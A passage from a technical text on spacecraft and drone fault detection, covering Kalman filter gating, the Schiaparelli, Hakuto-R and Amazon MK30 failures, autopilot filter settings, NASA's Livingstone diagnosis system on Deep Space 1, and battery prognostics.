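Gating means rejecting readings that score above a threshold, here 6.63. The score exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time if the sensor is healthy, the errors follow a normal distribution, and P and R are correct. The 80 m innovation scores 2.5, so it passes. The largest innovation that can pass is 131 m.

Suppose the next reading is 3,000 m higher than predicted. Its score is 9,000,000 / 2,600, or about 3,460, so the filter rejects it. This is the right result if the altimeter has failed, but if the lander has just flown over the edge of a cliff, the reading was correct and the filter has made a false rejection. The score alone can't distinguish these cases. The opposite error, a false acceptance, occurs when a wrong reading passes.

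In principle, a false rejection corrects itself, but this can take far too long. While the filter rejects readings, it makes no corrections, so P grows with every prediction, S grows with it, and eventually the reading passes. If the speed estimate in the example has a constant error of about 1 m/s, the typical altitude error grows by roughly 1 m every second, and the 3,000 m jump would pass the test only after about 19 minutes.

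False acceptance is harder to prevent when the error grows slowly. Suppose the altimeter's error increases by 10 m with every reading, no other sensor corrects the altitude, and P is again 2,500 before each comparison. After each reading, the filter absorbs 96% of the discrepancy into its estimate, so the next prediction already includes most of the error. The innovation settles at 10 / 0.96, or about 10.4 m, and stays there. Leaving out random noise, the two faults compare as follows:

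| | Sudden jump | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|
| Error added | 3,000 m, once | 10 m per reading |
| Innovation | 3,000 m | about 10.4 m |
| Score (threshold 6.63) | about 3,460 | about 0.04 |
| Result | Rejected | Accepted every time |
| Resulting altitude error after 300 readings | None | About 3,000 m |

The drift could continue indefinitely without failing the test. A program can look for drift by averaging the innovations, which average out to zero for a healthy sensor. With these numbers, though, it would take about 216 readings for the average to differ from zero by three standard deviations, and by then the altitude would be wrong by more than 2 km. Comparing the readings with those from a second type of altimeter would reveal the error much sooner.

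### An altitude below the ground: Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built the Schiaparelli lander to test its technology for landing on Mars. The lander crashed on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016*, the public version of the inquiry chaired by ESA's inspector general (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traces the crash to the second or so after the parachute opened.

The lander had a radar altimeter that measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. If the lander was tilted, this distance was longer than the altitude, so the software multiplied it by the cosine of the tilt angle. The software calculated the tilt using data from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains gyroscopes that measure how fast the lander is rotating. Starting from a known attitude, the software added up the rotation to track where the lander was pointing.

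The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing at about 2.5 cycles per second. For a moment it rotated faster than the IMU could measure, and the IMU correctly raised a flag to signal that it was saturated, meaning at the limit of its range. The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but The Planetary Society's *Schiaparelli investigation update; crash site in color from HiRISE* quotes an ESA statement that put the saturation at about one second. Throughout that time, the software assumed that the lander was rotating steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The resulting attitude estimate was wrong by about 165°, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down. At the same rate, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of only about 2.5°, and the inquiry concluded that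 the landing would then probably have succeeded.

The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally under its parachute. When the radar came on, it measured distances correctly. But the cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would have become an altitude of about −3.9 km.

The software did notice that something was wrong. It compared the changes in speed and altitude measured by the radar with those computed from the IMU, and this consistency check failed for more than five seconds. The designers had planned for this, but on the assumption that the radar would be the cause. They also reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so after five seconds the software had to use the radar regardless. It combined the correct distances with the wrong attitude and acted on the result:

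- Because the altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, the software released it.
- It started the braking thrusters, then switched them off three seconds later because the lander's estimated energy (a combination of height and speed) was below the landing threshold. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, they should have fired for 30 seconds.
- The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

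The lander wrongly accepted the rotation measurement, but its consistency check covered the radar. The IMU was not broken. Tests after the crash showed that it worked normally under rapid rotation, and the accelerometers had recorded the same swinging. The rotation had exceeded the IMU's range, which the designers had not expected because their parachute model left out the rapid changes in canopy area that occur at supersonic speed. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the same descent with its own model, many runs exceeded the IMU's limit. After the IMU's delivery, nobody had tested how it behaved when saturated.

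Simple rules would have caught the error. The inquiry recommended checking that altitude is never negative and that it does not change from 3.7 km to a negative value within a second. It also pointed out that an upside-down lander's radar would point at the sky and could not receive echoes from the ground. Detecting the error would not have been enough to save Schiaparelli, because the software had no other way to land. The inquiry thought the software could have used the radar measurements to work out the tilt again and land, but engineers would have had to program this before launch.

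### A correct reading rejected: Hakuto-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace made the opposite error on the Moon on 26 April 2023. Its first lander was upright and had slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for the last moments before touchdown, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

On the way to its landing site, the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km. Its laser rangefinder correctly measured the sudden increase in height, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129*. ispace (2023) explained that the software classified the sensor as faulty because the reading was so far from the expected altitude, and ignored the rangefinder from then on. Engineers had added this filter to protect the lander if an altimeter failed.

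The company's account does not include the threshold, but this is the same 3,000 m jump as in the worked example, caused here by a cliff. The rim accounts for only about 3 km of the final error of about 5 km, and the company does not explain the rest. Some of it may have built up after the rejection, when the lander was no longer using altimeter readings to correct its prediction.

The right filter design depended on the route. Over a flat plain, a sudden 3 km change in the reading would almost certainly be a sensor fault, so it would make sense to reject it. But ispace changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new approach. Using a terrain map would have helped more than improving the threshold. If the software had subtracted the mapped terrain height from the lander's estimated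 altitude, the predicted reading would also have jumped by 3 km at the rim, and the innovation would have stayed small. This works only if the estimate of the lander's horizontal position is accurate enough to determine when it is crossing the rim.

A check for impossible altitudes might also have revealed the problem, though late. The lander was still descending when its computed altitude reached zero, whereas a real touchdown would have stopped it. At 1 m/s, the remaining 5 km would have taken more than 80 minutes, so the software would have had to speed up the descent and then brake again with whatever fuel was left.

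### A rangefinder that started too late: Hakuto-R Mission 2

The company's second lander, RESILIENCE, crashed on 6 June 2025 after another altimeter problem, this time in the rangefinder itself. Sookdeo (2025) reported in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder* that it gave no altitude reading until the lander was less than half a mile (800 m) above the ground. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that the last data came from a height of 193 m, where the lander was still moving at 42 m/s. At that speed, it would reach the ground in less than five seconds.

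An innovation test doesn't help here, because there is no innovation without a reading. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reported the company's statement that its software corrections from the first mission had worked. In its own analysis, ispace (2025) found no sign that engineers had mounted the rangefinder in the wrong direction or that the lander had tilted abnormally. It concluded that the rangefinder had probably either deteriorated during the flight or never performed as well as expected. Such internal degradation might have been detectable on the way to the Moon, while a weak design should show up in tests on Earth. According to jatan.space, the rangefinder was a different model from the one on the first mission because the supplier had discontinued the earlier one.

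An outside review published in March 2026 made seven recommendations, including more resources for testing, better fault detection and recovery, and terrain-relative navigation, according to ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026). A lander with terrain-relative navigation compares its view of the ground with a stored map to work out where it is. This could address the causes of both crashes, because the software could anticipate crater rims and would have position information that does not come from the rangefinder. The method needs a recognisable view of the surface, so it can still fail in darkness or in dust raised by the engine.

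### Two drones that shut down in the air: Amazon's MK30

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the first had dropped its package and returned to land when it cut power to all six propellers at a height of 217 ft (66 m). The second cut power to its propellers at 183 ft (56 m). Nobody was hurt.

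According to NTSB documents reviewed by Bloomberg, faulty readings from the drones' lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, caused the software to register the drones as landed and stop their propellers. A recent software update had made the lidar more likely to give false readings in rain. The report does not describe the exact mechanism, but raindrops can cause false readings by reflecting some of the laser light before it reaches the ground.

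Sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg describes a light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record of one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which does not mention rain. The sources agree on the false altitude and the update, but the role of rain is uncertain.

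The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which were pushed in when the drone touched the ground. The MK30 lacked this backup. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27's software confirmed a landing when two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. If so, a false lidar reading could not have stopped the propellers unless at least one switch had also failed. Three unnamed sources said the switches might have prevented the crashes. This claim did not come from the NTSB, but the reported voting rule supports it. Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors.

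The company later found a similar problem near Phoenix, where dust could in rare cases make the altitude data inaccurate. It changed the altitude-sensing system, and the FAA approved the changes in March 2025. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so a single bad lidar reading can't cause a crash, but it declined to explain how they work.

A drone can detect that it has landed without using its altitude. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, the land detector for multicopters checks for low thrust and no vertical movement, horizontal movement or rotation. These conditions must persist through three stages, which together take about a second by default. A drone descending steadily at 66 m needs nearly as much thrust as one hovering, so it should fail the low-thrust condition whatever its lidar reads. According to PX4's documentation, one weakness is that a condition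 counts as true if the sensor needed to check it is missing.

### How PX4 and ArduPilot set their tests

PX4 and ArduPilot, the other main open-source autopilot, publish their code and settings, so their checks are easier to examine than Amazon's. Both use an extended Kalman filter, a version for nonlinear systems. These are the main default rules for height, which users can change in part:

| | PX4 (EKF2) | ArduPilot (EKF3) |
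|---|---|---|
| Largest accepted innovation | 5 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations |
| Time limit on continuous rejection | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the filter also has a measurement of vertical speed |
| Parallel filters | One for each chosen combination of IMU and compass | One for each chosen IMU |
| Advantage in test ratio before another filter gains credit | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both programs report a test ratio, which is the score divided by the square of the number of standard deviations allowed. They reject a reading if its ratio is above 1. With a limit of five standard deviations, the ratio is innovation² / (25S), and the 3,000 m jump in the worked example has a ratio of about 138.

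This gate is much wider than the 99% threshold. If its noise is normally distributed, a healthy sensor that delivers 20 readings a second would fail the 99% test every five seconds on average, but would exceed five standard deviations only about once a day. The wider gate also accepts larger errors. In the example, the largest accepted innovation rises from 131 m to 255 m.

ArduPilot also has a failsafe for multicopters. By default, it lands the vehicle if two of the three ratios for compass, position and velocity stay above 0.8 for one second. The failsafe does not use the height ratio, so a rejected altimeter does not trigger it by itself.

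### Resetting after a time limit

A timed reset is the most direct fix for a false rejection. If the filter rejects a sensor continuously for a set time, it discards its own altitude estimate and restarts from the sensor's reading. With a five-second limit, the first ispace lander would have corrected its altitude estimate soon after passing the crater rim.

The reset assumes that a long disagreement is more likely to come from the filter than from the sensor. If a blocked lens makes a lidar read zero for ten seconds, the reset replaces a correct altitude with a false one. PX4 reduces this risk by checking whether another height source is still passing its test. If one is, PX4 stops using the failing sensor. It resets the altitude only when no working source is left. A drone can usually fall back on air pressure or satellite navigation. The Moon has no useful atmosphere and no satellite navigation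 system, so a lander with one altimeter has to choose between the altimeter and its prediction.

Schiaparelli's five-second rule was also a kind of timed override, and it correctly accepted the radar readings. It failed because the error was in the attitude estimate, which the override left unchanged. A reset also does not correct slow drift, because the filter never rejects the drifting sensor.

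### Adapting the noise estimate

An adaptive filter changes R during operation. One common method averages the squares of recent innovations and subtracts P, because for a correct filter the average should equal P + R. If the innovations in the worked example grow to a typical size of 100 m, their average square is 10,000, so the new R is 10,000 − 2,500 = 7,500, and K falls from 0.96 to 0.25. The filter still uses the altimeter, but each reading has about a quarter of its former influence. This method suits cases where rain or dust makes readings noisier without making them consistently too high or too low.

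The calculation attributes all the extra error to the sensor, which can be wrong. At the crater rim, an adaptive filter that responded to a single 3,000 m innovation would raise R to almost 9 million. The valid reading would then pass the test instead of being rejected, but K would be so small that the altitude estimate would move by only 0.8 m. During slow drift, the innovations stay small, so the filter does not raise R.

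Designers can also include known uncertainty about the terrain from the start. If they expect the ground to vary by about 1,000 m, S in the example rises to 1,002,600, and the jump at the rim scores 9.0. The jump then fails the 99% test but passes a test at five standard deviations. However, the five-standard-deviation test would also accept altimeter faults of up to 5 km, which makes it nearly useless close to the ground.

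By default, PX4 uses a fixed formula to set a rangefinder's assumed noise according to distance, instead of estimating the noise from the innovations. The formula combines a base error of 10 cm with an error of 5% of the distance, so the typical error at 20 m is about 1 m. For satellite positions, both autopilots use the accuracy that the receiver reports, which helps only if the receiver's estimate is reasonable.

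### Running several filters at once

A vehicle with two IMUs can run a separate filter for each one and navigate using the filter whose predictions agree best with the other sensors. If one IMU saturates or develops an offset, the differences between its filter's predictions and the other sensors' measurements grow, while those for the other filter stay small. PX4 runs one filter for every combination of the selected IMUs and compasses, so two of each give four filters.

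ArduPilot calls its parallel filters lanes and gives each one an error score based on its test ratios, including the ratio for height. The software looks for a replacement if the active lane becomes unhealthy or its score rises above 1. It can also switch from a healthy lane, but only to one that has performed better over time. To prevent constant switching, it ignores small differences when comparing performance and excludes any lane that was active within the last ten seconds.

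Parallel filters have trouble with common-mode failures. If Schiaparelli had carried two identical IMUs, the violent swing would probably have saturated both, and the two filters would have computed similar wrong attitudes. A second IMU with a wider measuring range would have been more useful. Sensors that all the filters share are also a problem. ArduPilot can give its lanes different barometers, compasses, airspeed sensors and satellite receivers, but not different rangefinders. If one faulty lidar feeds every lane, the innovations grow in all of them, and no lane is a better choice.

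PX4 therefore has a separate test for an obstructed rangefinder. It compares the measured distance's rate of change to the filter's estimate of vertical speed. If a drone descends at 1 m/s and the measured distance stays at 20 cm, the two disagree, so PX4 stops using the rangefinder. It accepts the sensor again only after the two rates have agreed for at least a second while the drone climbs or descends at 0.5 m/s or more.

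The test assumes the ground below has a constant height, so PX4 applies it only when the drone is not moving horizontally. Otherwise, flying over a wall or a roof would look like a sensor fault, just as the crater rim did on the Moon. PX4 also disables the test when the rangefinder is the main source of height, because the vertical speed would then depend partly on the sensor under test. Because the test uses only changes in distance, a rangefinder that always reads 2 m too long will pass it.

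## Diagnosing failed components on Deep Space 1

An innovation test can reject a bad reading, but it doesn't identify which part has broken or how to respond. Remote Agent, a set of artificial intelligence programs, did both. NASA tested it in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to try out 12 new technologies, including Remote Agent. The programs commanded part of the spacecraft for 29 hours and later for another six. Ground controllers gave them goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation, and the programs worked out the individual commands.

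Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks, the executive broke each task into commands and sent them, and a program called Livingstone diagnosed faults and proposed repairs.

### A list of modes for every component

Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, describe how Livingstone represents a machine. Each component has a short list of modes. Some are normal, such as "open" and "closed" for a valve, and others are failures, such as "stuck closed". At each step, a component makes either its normal transition or one of its failure transitions. For example, a closed valve told to open normally moves to "open", but it may instead move to "stuck closed". Each transition has a probability, which Williams and Nayak assume for simplicity doesn't depend on the system's state.

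Each mode has rules that describe how a component behaves in that mode. When a valve is closed, for example, nothing flows in or out. The rules use qualitative values such as "zero" or "high" instead of exact measurements, so engineers can write them before they know exactly how the hardware will perform. Separate programs called monitors convert the sensor data into these values. Even without exact measurements, Livingstone can work out which thrusters may have failed from the direction in which the spacecraft is turning off course, if the model includes the direction each thruster pushes.

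Sensors are components too, with their own failure modes. The Deep Space 1 model, which Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, set out in detail, had 57 components, including these:

| Component | Number | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| Power switch | 12 | On, off, stuck on, stuck off, unknown and two others |
| Sensor that reports a switch's position | 12 | Normal, stuck on, stuck off, unknown |
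| Current sensor | 3 | Normal, unknown |
| Remote terminal (a device's connection to the data bus) | 6 | Normal, failed but resettable, failed but recoverable by turning the power off and on, unknown |
| Thruster valve | 8 | Normal, stuck closed, unknown |
| Power bus | 3 | Normal |

The unknown mode has no rules for how a component behaves, so it is consistent with any sensor reading. Livingstone can use it to register a failure that nobody had listed. The engineers gave the power buses no failure mode because they considered a bus failure too unlikely, and too fatal to the spacecraft, to be worth diagnosing.

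### From a command to a diagnosis

Livingstone receives a copy of every command the executive sends, and then works through four steps:

1. **Predict.** It takes its latest estimate of every component's mode, assumes that each component responds normally to the command, and uses the rules to derive what the sensors should read.
2. **Find a conflict.** If a reading contradicts the prediction, Livingstone traces which assumptions produced it. These assumptions can't all be true, and together they form a conflict.
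3. **Search.** It tries other sets of transitions in order of probability until it finds one or more that are consistent with the readings.
4. **Report.** It sends the resulting modes to the executive.

The conflict makes the search fast enough to be practical. A switch has seven modes and its sensor has four, which gives 28 combinations. Twelve such pairs have about 2 × 10¹⁷ combinations, far too many to check. Suppose the conflict consists of the assumptions that switch 3 and its sensor both worked. Every explanation that includes both assumptions is impossible, whatever the other 55 components are doing, so Livingstone only has to check explanations that change at least one of them. Williams and Nayak tested the program on a simulated spacecraft with 80 components, a simplified version of the Saturn probe Cassini. In seven fault scenarios, it checked four to 16 candidates, and each diagnosis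 took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time.

The ranking follows Bayes' rule:

p(T | O) ∝ p(O | T) × p(T)

Here T is a set of transitions, one for each component, and O is the set of readings. If T contradicts the readings, p(O | T) is zero and Livingstone discards T. If T implies the readings, p(O | T) is 1, so the ranking depends only on the prior probability p(T). Williams and Nayak acknowledge that p(O | T) is hard to estimate when T allows the readings without implying them, as with the unknown mode, and that this estimation needs more research.

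### A camera that stays on

Suppose the executive commands a camera to turn off, but the switch's status sensor still reads "on". In this example, the invented probabilities are 0.001 that the switch has stuck and 0.01 that the sensor is faulty. For simplicity, a faulty sensor always gives the wrong reading.

Either fault explains the reading, and the sensor fault is ten times likelier. Livingstone can then use an independent observation, from a current sensor on the camera's circuit that also has a 0.01 chance of being faulty. The table shows the approximate prior probability of the faults that each explanation needs:

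| Explanation | Status sensor reads "on" | Current sensor also reads 0.3 A | Current sensor reads zero instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch is stuck on | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| The switch is off and the status sensor is faulty | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

If current is flowing, a stuck switch alone explains both readings. The alternative now requires two faulty sensors, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. This reverses the original diagnosis, because a stuck switch is now ten times more likely. If the current is zero, the original diagnosis becomes much stronger, because a stuck switch would also require a faulty current sensor.

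As with the frozen vanes, a cause shared by both sensors would make these figures wrong. On Deep Space 1, the switch sensors and current sensors belonged to one power distribution unit, which had a single remote terminal. If that terminal repeated old data, both readings could be wrong at once. The Deep Space 1 team accounted for this by modeling the terminal as a component with its own failure modes. In the example, a terminal fault that affected both readings and had a prior of 0.002 would be twice as likely as the stuck switch. A shared cause missing from the model would still lead to the wrong ranking.

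### Repairing a fault or changing the plan

When the executive needs a repair, Livingstone uses the same model and search method it uses for diagnosis to find the command that restores the required condition with the fewest resources. Williams and Nayak give the example of a main engine that overheats while Cassini needs thrust. The spacecraft can switch to its other engine by firing pyro valves, which can change position only once. Livingstone should choose the option that fires two pyro valves and opens some ordinary valves, because other options use up more pyro valves.

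A repair can also cause new problems. On Deep Space 1, the mechanism that pointed the engine and the one that pointed the solar panels shared an electronics board. Turning the board off and on to fix the engine's connection would temporarily stop the spacecraft from controlling its solar panels. The executive therefore gave Livingstone both the conditions a repair had to restore and those it had to preserve.

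If every repair fails, the executive abandons the plan, puts the spacecraft in standby and sends the planner an updated description of its condition, including which device no longer works. The planner then writes a new plan that achieves as many goals as possible without that device. Generating a plan took 50 to 90 minutes on Deep Space 1's computer, which is acceptable during a long cruise but far too slow during a landing.

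### Four simulated faults

The team couldn't count on a component failing during the experiment, so they fed Remote Agent false monitor readings. As a safeguard, the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection would shut Remote Agent down if it took too long to deal with a problem. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes four simulated faults:

- **A camera stuck on.** On 17 May, the readings indicated that the camera would not turn off. The planner produced a new plan that left it on and allowed for the power it used.
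- **A failed electronics unit.** On 21 May, Remote Agent restored the unit by resetting it.
- **A failed sensor.** Livingstone correctly attributed the false reading to the sensor and not to the device it measured.
- **A thruster stuck off.** Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

According to Bernard and colleagues, Livingstone could use the attitude error to narrow the thruster fault to a pair of valves, but not to determine which one had stuck. It could still recommend a change of control mode, because the change would work whichever valve was stuck.

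These results are good evidence that diagnosis, repair and replanning worked together on a real spacecraft. They are weaker evidence of how the system would handle real faults, because the engineers chose false readings that matched failures already in the model. A real component might have failed in a way that produced a different pattern of readings.

### A deadlock and a lost message

Two real faults occurred during the experiment, both in software that Livingstone's model did not cover. On the morning of 18 May, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule. The spacecraft was in no danger, but the team stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete.

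*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) traces the problem to two threads, which are parts of the executive that run at the same time. The programmers had left out code that should have kept the threads from interfering with each other. If the threads ran in the wrong order, they would deadlock, each waiting indefinitely for the other. The deadlock had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground.

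In JPL's press release, a developer credits Remote Agent with listing possible reasons for the bug. The technical reports describe a smaller role for the software. Engineers found the cause using its detailed telemetry, which showed that it was still running but had stopped executing the plan.

The team wrote a correction and designed a new six-hour test within about a day. Deep Space 1's managers approved the test but not the correction, which they thought had not been tested enough. The deadlock did not recur during the test on 21 May, but a message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error happened to be harmless, and the test completed the remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues never found out why the message was lost. They note that resending the monitor values at regular intervals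 would have avoided the problem, and that they had known about this weakness before the flight.

### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One

In September 2004, NASA uploaded a new version, Livingstone 2, to the satellite Earth Observing One. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, describes 17 test scenarios, 15 with one simulated fault each and two with none. They had completed eight without technical problems when they wrote the paper.

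One aim was to show that the program could report several explanations, ranked by likelihood, and revise the ranking when new evidence arrived. In the camera example, a program that keeps only the likeliest explanation after the first reading records that the status sensor is faulty and the camera is off. When the current sensor then reads 0.3 A, the program has to add another fault. A faulty current sensor (probability 0.01) is likelier than a switch that fails at that moment (0.001), so the program records that both sensors are faulty and the camera is still off. A program that had kept the stuck switch as an alternative explanation could return to it.

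Livingstone 2 also had to handle readings taken while a component was changing state. If one sensor has sent a new value and another has not, comparing them can produce a false alarm. The model therefore included intermediate modes to give the readings time to settle, such as one for a camera moving from standby to imaging. Livingstone 2 could keep diagnosing other components in the meantime.

Hayden and colleagues argue that a model of this kind might have saved Mars Polar Lander. Investigators believe its software shut down the engine while the lander was still in the air, after a brief signal from the touchdown sensors. A model that linked touchdown to altitude would have detected the conflict and most likely diagnosed a faulty sensor. This is plausible, and the same rule would have been useful on Amazon's drones. But the argument benefits from hindsight, because the engineers would have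 had to include that link before the flight.

The Earth Observing One test was also fairly limited, since its model covered two imaging instruments and a data recorder. Hayden acknowledged in *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* that this was easier than monitoring all the critical systems of an operational spacecraft.

### What the models require

This method's main advantage is that its diagnoses are specific enough to act on. The executive can use "Switch 3 is stuck on" to choose a repair, the planner can use it to avoid plans the fault rules out, and an engineer can check which readings led to it. A filter that rejects an altimeter reading doesn't produce a diagnosis that can be acted on or checked in this way.

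Engineers have to write Livingstone's models by hand. Livingstone was the most stable part of Remote Agent, accounting for 85 of the project's 580 problem reports, compared with 233 for the planner. Its models went unchanged for about a year and a half, but testing them was harder. Bernard and colleagues found that different parts of the models could rest on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down, and that even a small change required laborious checks. They sometimes left a model unchanged and avoided the situation that would have required the change. Remote Agent as a whole, including the planner and the executive, cost $8 million over four years.

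Engineers also have to foresee the faults. The unknown mode lets Livingstone detect a failure they didn't list, but the mode has no rules, so Livingstone can't predict how the component will respond to a command. It can work around the component if there is a substitute, but it has no basis for choosing a repair.

Discrete modes suit switches and valves better than they suit parts that wear gradually. A motor that delivers 80% of its normal torque fits neither "normal" nor "failed" very well, so engineers would have to choose a cut-off. The monitors have a similar problem with readings near the boundary between two categories.

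### Particle filters over modes

A particle filter can combine discrete modes with continuous measurements. It represents uncertainty with many guesses, called particles, each of which contains a mode and values for quantities such as speed or temperature. At each step, the filter randomly selects each particle's next mode according to the transition probabilities and predicts a sensor reading using the equations for that mode. It then gives more weight to particles whose predictions are close to the actual reading, and copies particles in proportion to their weights. The share of particles in a mode approximates that mode's probability.

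Suppose a healthy wheel motor draws 1.0 A, a jammed one draws 1.6 A, and the typical measurement error is 0.2 A. A reading of 1.5 A is about 20 times more likely if the motor is jammed than if it is healthy. If one particle in 1,000 starts in the jammed mode, the odds of a jam rise from about 1:1,000 to 1:50 after one such reading, 2:5 after two and 8:1 after three. A monitor that treated every reading below 1.55 A as normal would have detected no fault.

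Particle filters still need a model for every mode, and they can miss rare faults. If a fault has a probability of one in 100,000 per step, a filter with 1,000 particles will take about 100 steps, on average, before one particle enters that mode. Until then, the filter gives the fault a probability of zero, however strong the evidence. Designers can use more particles, or make the filter sample dangerous faults more often than their true probability warrants and reduce those particles' weights to compensate. Livingstone avoids this problem because it considers rare modes as soon as the readings have ruled out the more likely ones.

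## Predicting wear in batteries and rover wheels

Unlike the sudden faults that Livingstone diagnosed, wear builds up over months, at a rate that depends on how the machine is used. It also limits what the machine can do later, so a flight that was safe last year may be too long for the same aircraft today. A control program therefore needs to predict wear as well as diagnose it.

Engineers call this kind of forecasting prognostics. Its main product is an estimate of remaining useful life, the time or use left before a component no longer meets its requirement. The calculation needs a measure of damage d, a rule g for how use adds to it, and a limit D:

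d(t + 1) = d(t) + g(d(t), u(t))

remaining useful life = the smallest n for which d(t + n) ≥ D

Here u(t) is the use at step t, such as the current drawn from a battery or the roughness of the ground under a wheel. The function g also depends on d because existing damage affects how fast more accumulates. Neither the present damage nor the future use is known exactly, so the program simulates many possible futures and records when each reaches the limit. If 50 of 1,000 simulated batteries fail within eight flights, the estimated chance of failure within eight flights is 5%.

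In *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Autonomous Flight System Tracking and Health Monitoring*, Corbetta, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) sort the uncertainty in such a forecast into four groups: the model, the numerical method, the measurements and the inputs. The inputs include future weather and operating conditions, which inspecting the machine cannot reveal. Corbetta and colleagues also argue that a vehicle that chooses its own route may be harder to forecast than one that follows a fixed plan, because it has many more possible futures.

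### A fuel gauge for an electric aircraft

*Modeling for Battery Prognostics*, by Kulkarni, Goebel and colleagues, distinguishes a battery's end of discharge, when it runs out of charge on one flight, from its end of life, when it can no longer hold enough charge for the job. The end of discharge is minutes away and the end of life may be hundreds of flights away, but the two are connected because a worn battery runs out of charge sooner on each flight.

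NASA has studied batteries on the Edge 540, a remote-controlled, one-third-scale electric model of an aerobatic aircraft. It weighs 21.5 kg and has four lithium-polymer battery packs. The charge left in a battery is harder to gauge than the fuel left in a tank because a battery's capacity shrinks with age. A battery's voltage also falls as it empties, so the motors must draw more current for the same power. For example, 1,000 W takes 25 A at 40 V and almost 29 A at 35 V.

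Bole, Daigle and Gorospe, in *Online Prediction of Battery Discharge and Estimation of Parasitic Loads*, model each pack as a simple electrical circuit. A large capacitor stands for the stored charge, and smaller capacitors and resistors reproduce the way the voltage sags under load and recovers afterwards. The state of charge is

SOC = 1 − (q_max − q_b) / C_max

where q_max is the most charge the battery can hold, q_b is the charge it holds now, and C_max is the most that can be drawn from it in practice. The aircraft measures current and voltage but not charge. An unscented Kalman filter, another version of the filter for nonlinear systems, uses the current to predict the voltage, compares this with the measured voltage and corrects its estimate of the charge.

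The program then needs to predict how much power the rest of the flight will take. Bole and colleagues calculate this from the flight plan:

P = v(D + mg sin α + ma) / (η_p η_e)

In this formula, v is the airspeed, D the drag, m the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, α the angle of climb and a the acceleration. The two efficiencies, 0.77 for the propeller and 0.85 for the motors and electronics, account for losses. With the drag values fitted to the aircraft, level flight takes about 1,260 W at 23 m/s and about 1,920 W at 29 m/s. Flying 26% faster therefore uses 52% more power, so an otherwise good forecast can be wrong if the pilot speeds up to get home in a headwind.

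To allow for this, the program assumes that the actual power may be up to 30% above or below the calculated value. It covers this range with only three simulations per battery estimate. Its sampling method places the three points at the mean and at √3 standard deviations on either side. A uniform distribution of ±30% has a standard deviation of 17.3%, so the outer points fall on the two limits.

### How future load widens the forecast

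Suppose, with invented figures, that the battery is at 80% charge, the aircraft should land before it falls to 30%, and the planned flight uses five percentage points a minute. The expected flying time left is 50 / 5 = 10 minutes. The filter's charge estimate could be wrong by two points either way, and the load by 30%:

| What is uncertain | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Charge (78% to 82%) | 9.6 min | 10.4 min |
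| Load (3.5 to 6.5 points a minute) | 7.7 min | 14.3 min |
| Both | 7.4 min | 14.9 min |

Nearly all the spread in the forecast comes from the load, which depends on what the pilot and the wind will do, so a perfect charge sensor would barely narrow it. The range is also lopsided because the time left is the available charge divided by the load. A 30% lower load adds 4.3 minutes, while a 30% higher one removes only 2.3 minutes.

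The range narrows as the flight goes on. If the load is as planned for five minutes, the charge falls to 55%, and the same calculation gives 3.5 to 7.7 more minutes. The load is no more predictable than before, but less of the flight is left for it to affect.

Bole and colleagues found the same pattern when they replayed the current from a real flight on a battery test stand. At the start, the predicted charge at the end of the 810-second flight plan ranged from about 10% to 55%, and the worst-case prediction had the voltage falling too low after about 700 seconds. Within three minutes, even the worst-case prediction had the battery lasting to the end. A wide forecast can still be enough to make a decision if its whole range falls on the safe side of the limit. If the limit lies inside the range, the program also needs the probability of each outcome, a problem Bole and colleagues left to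 future work.

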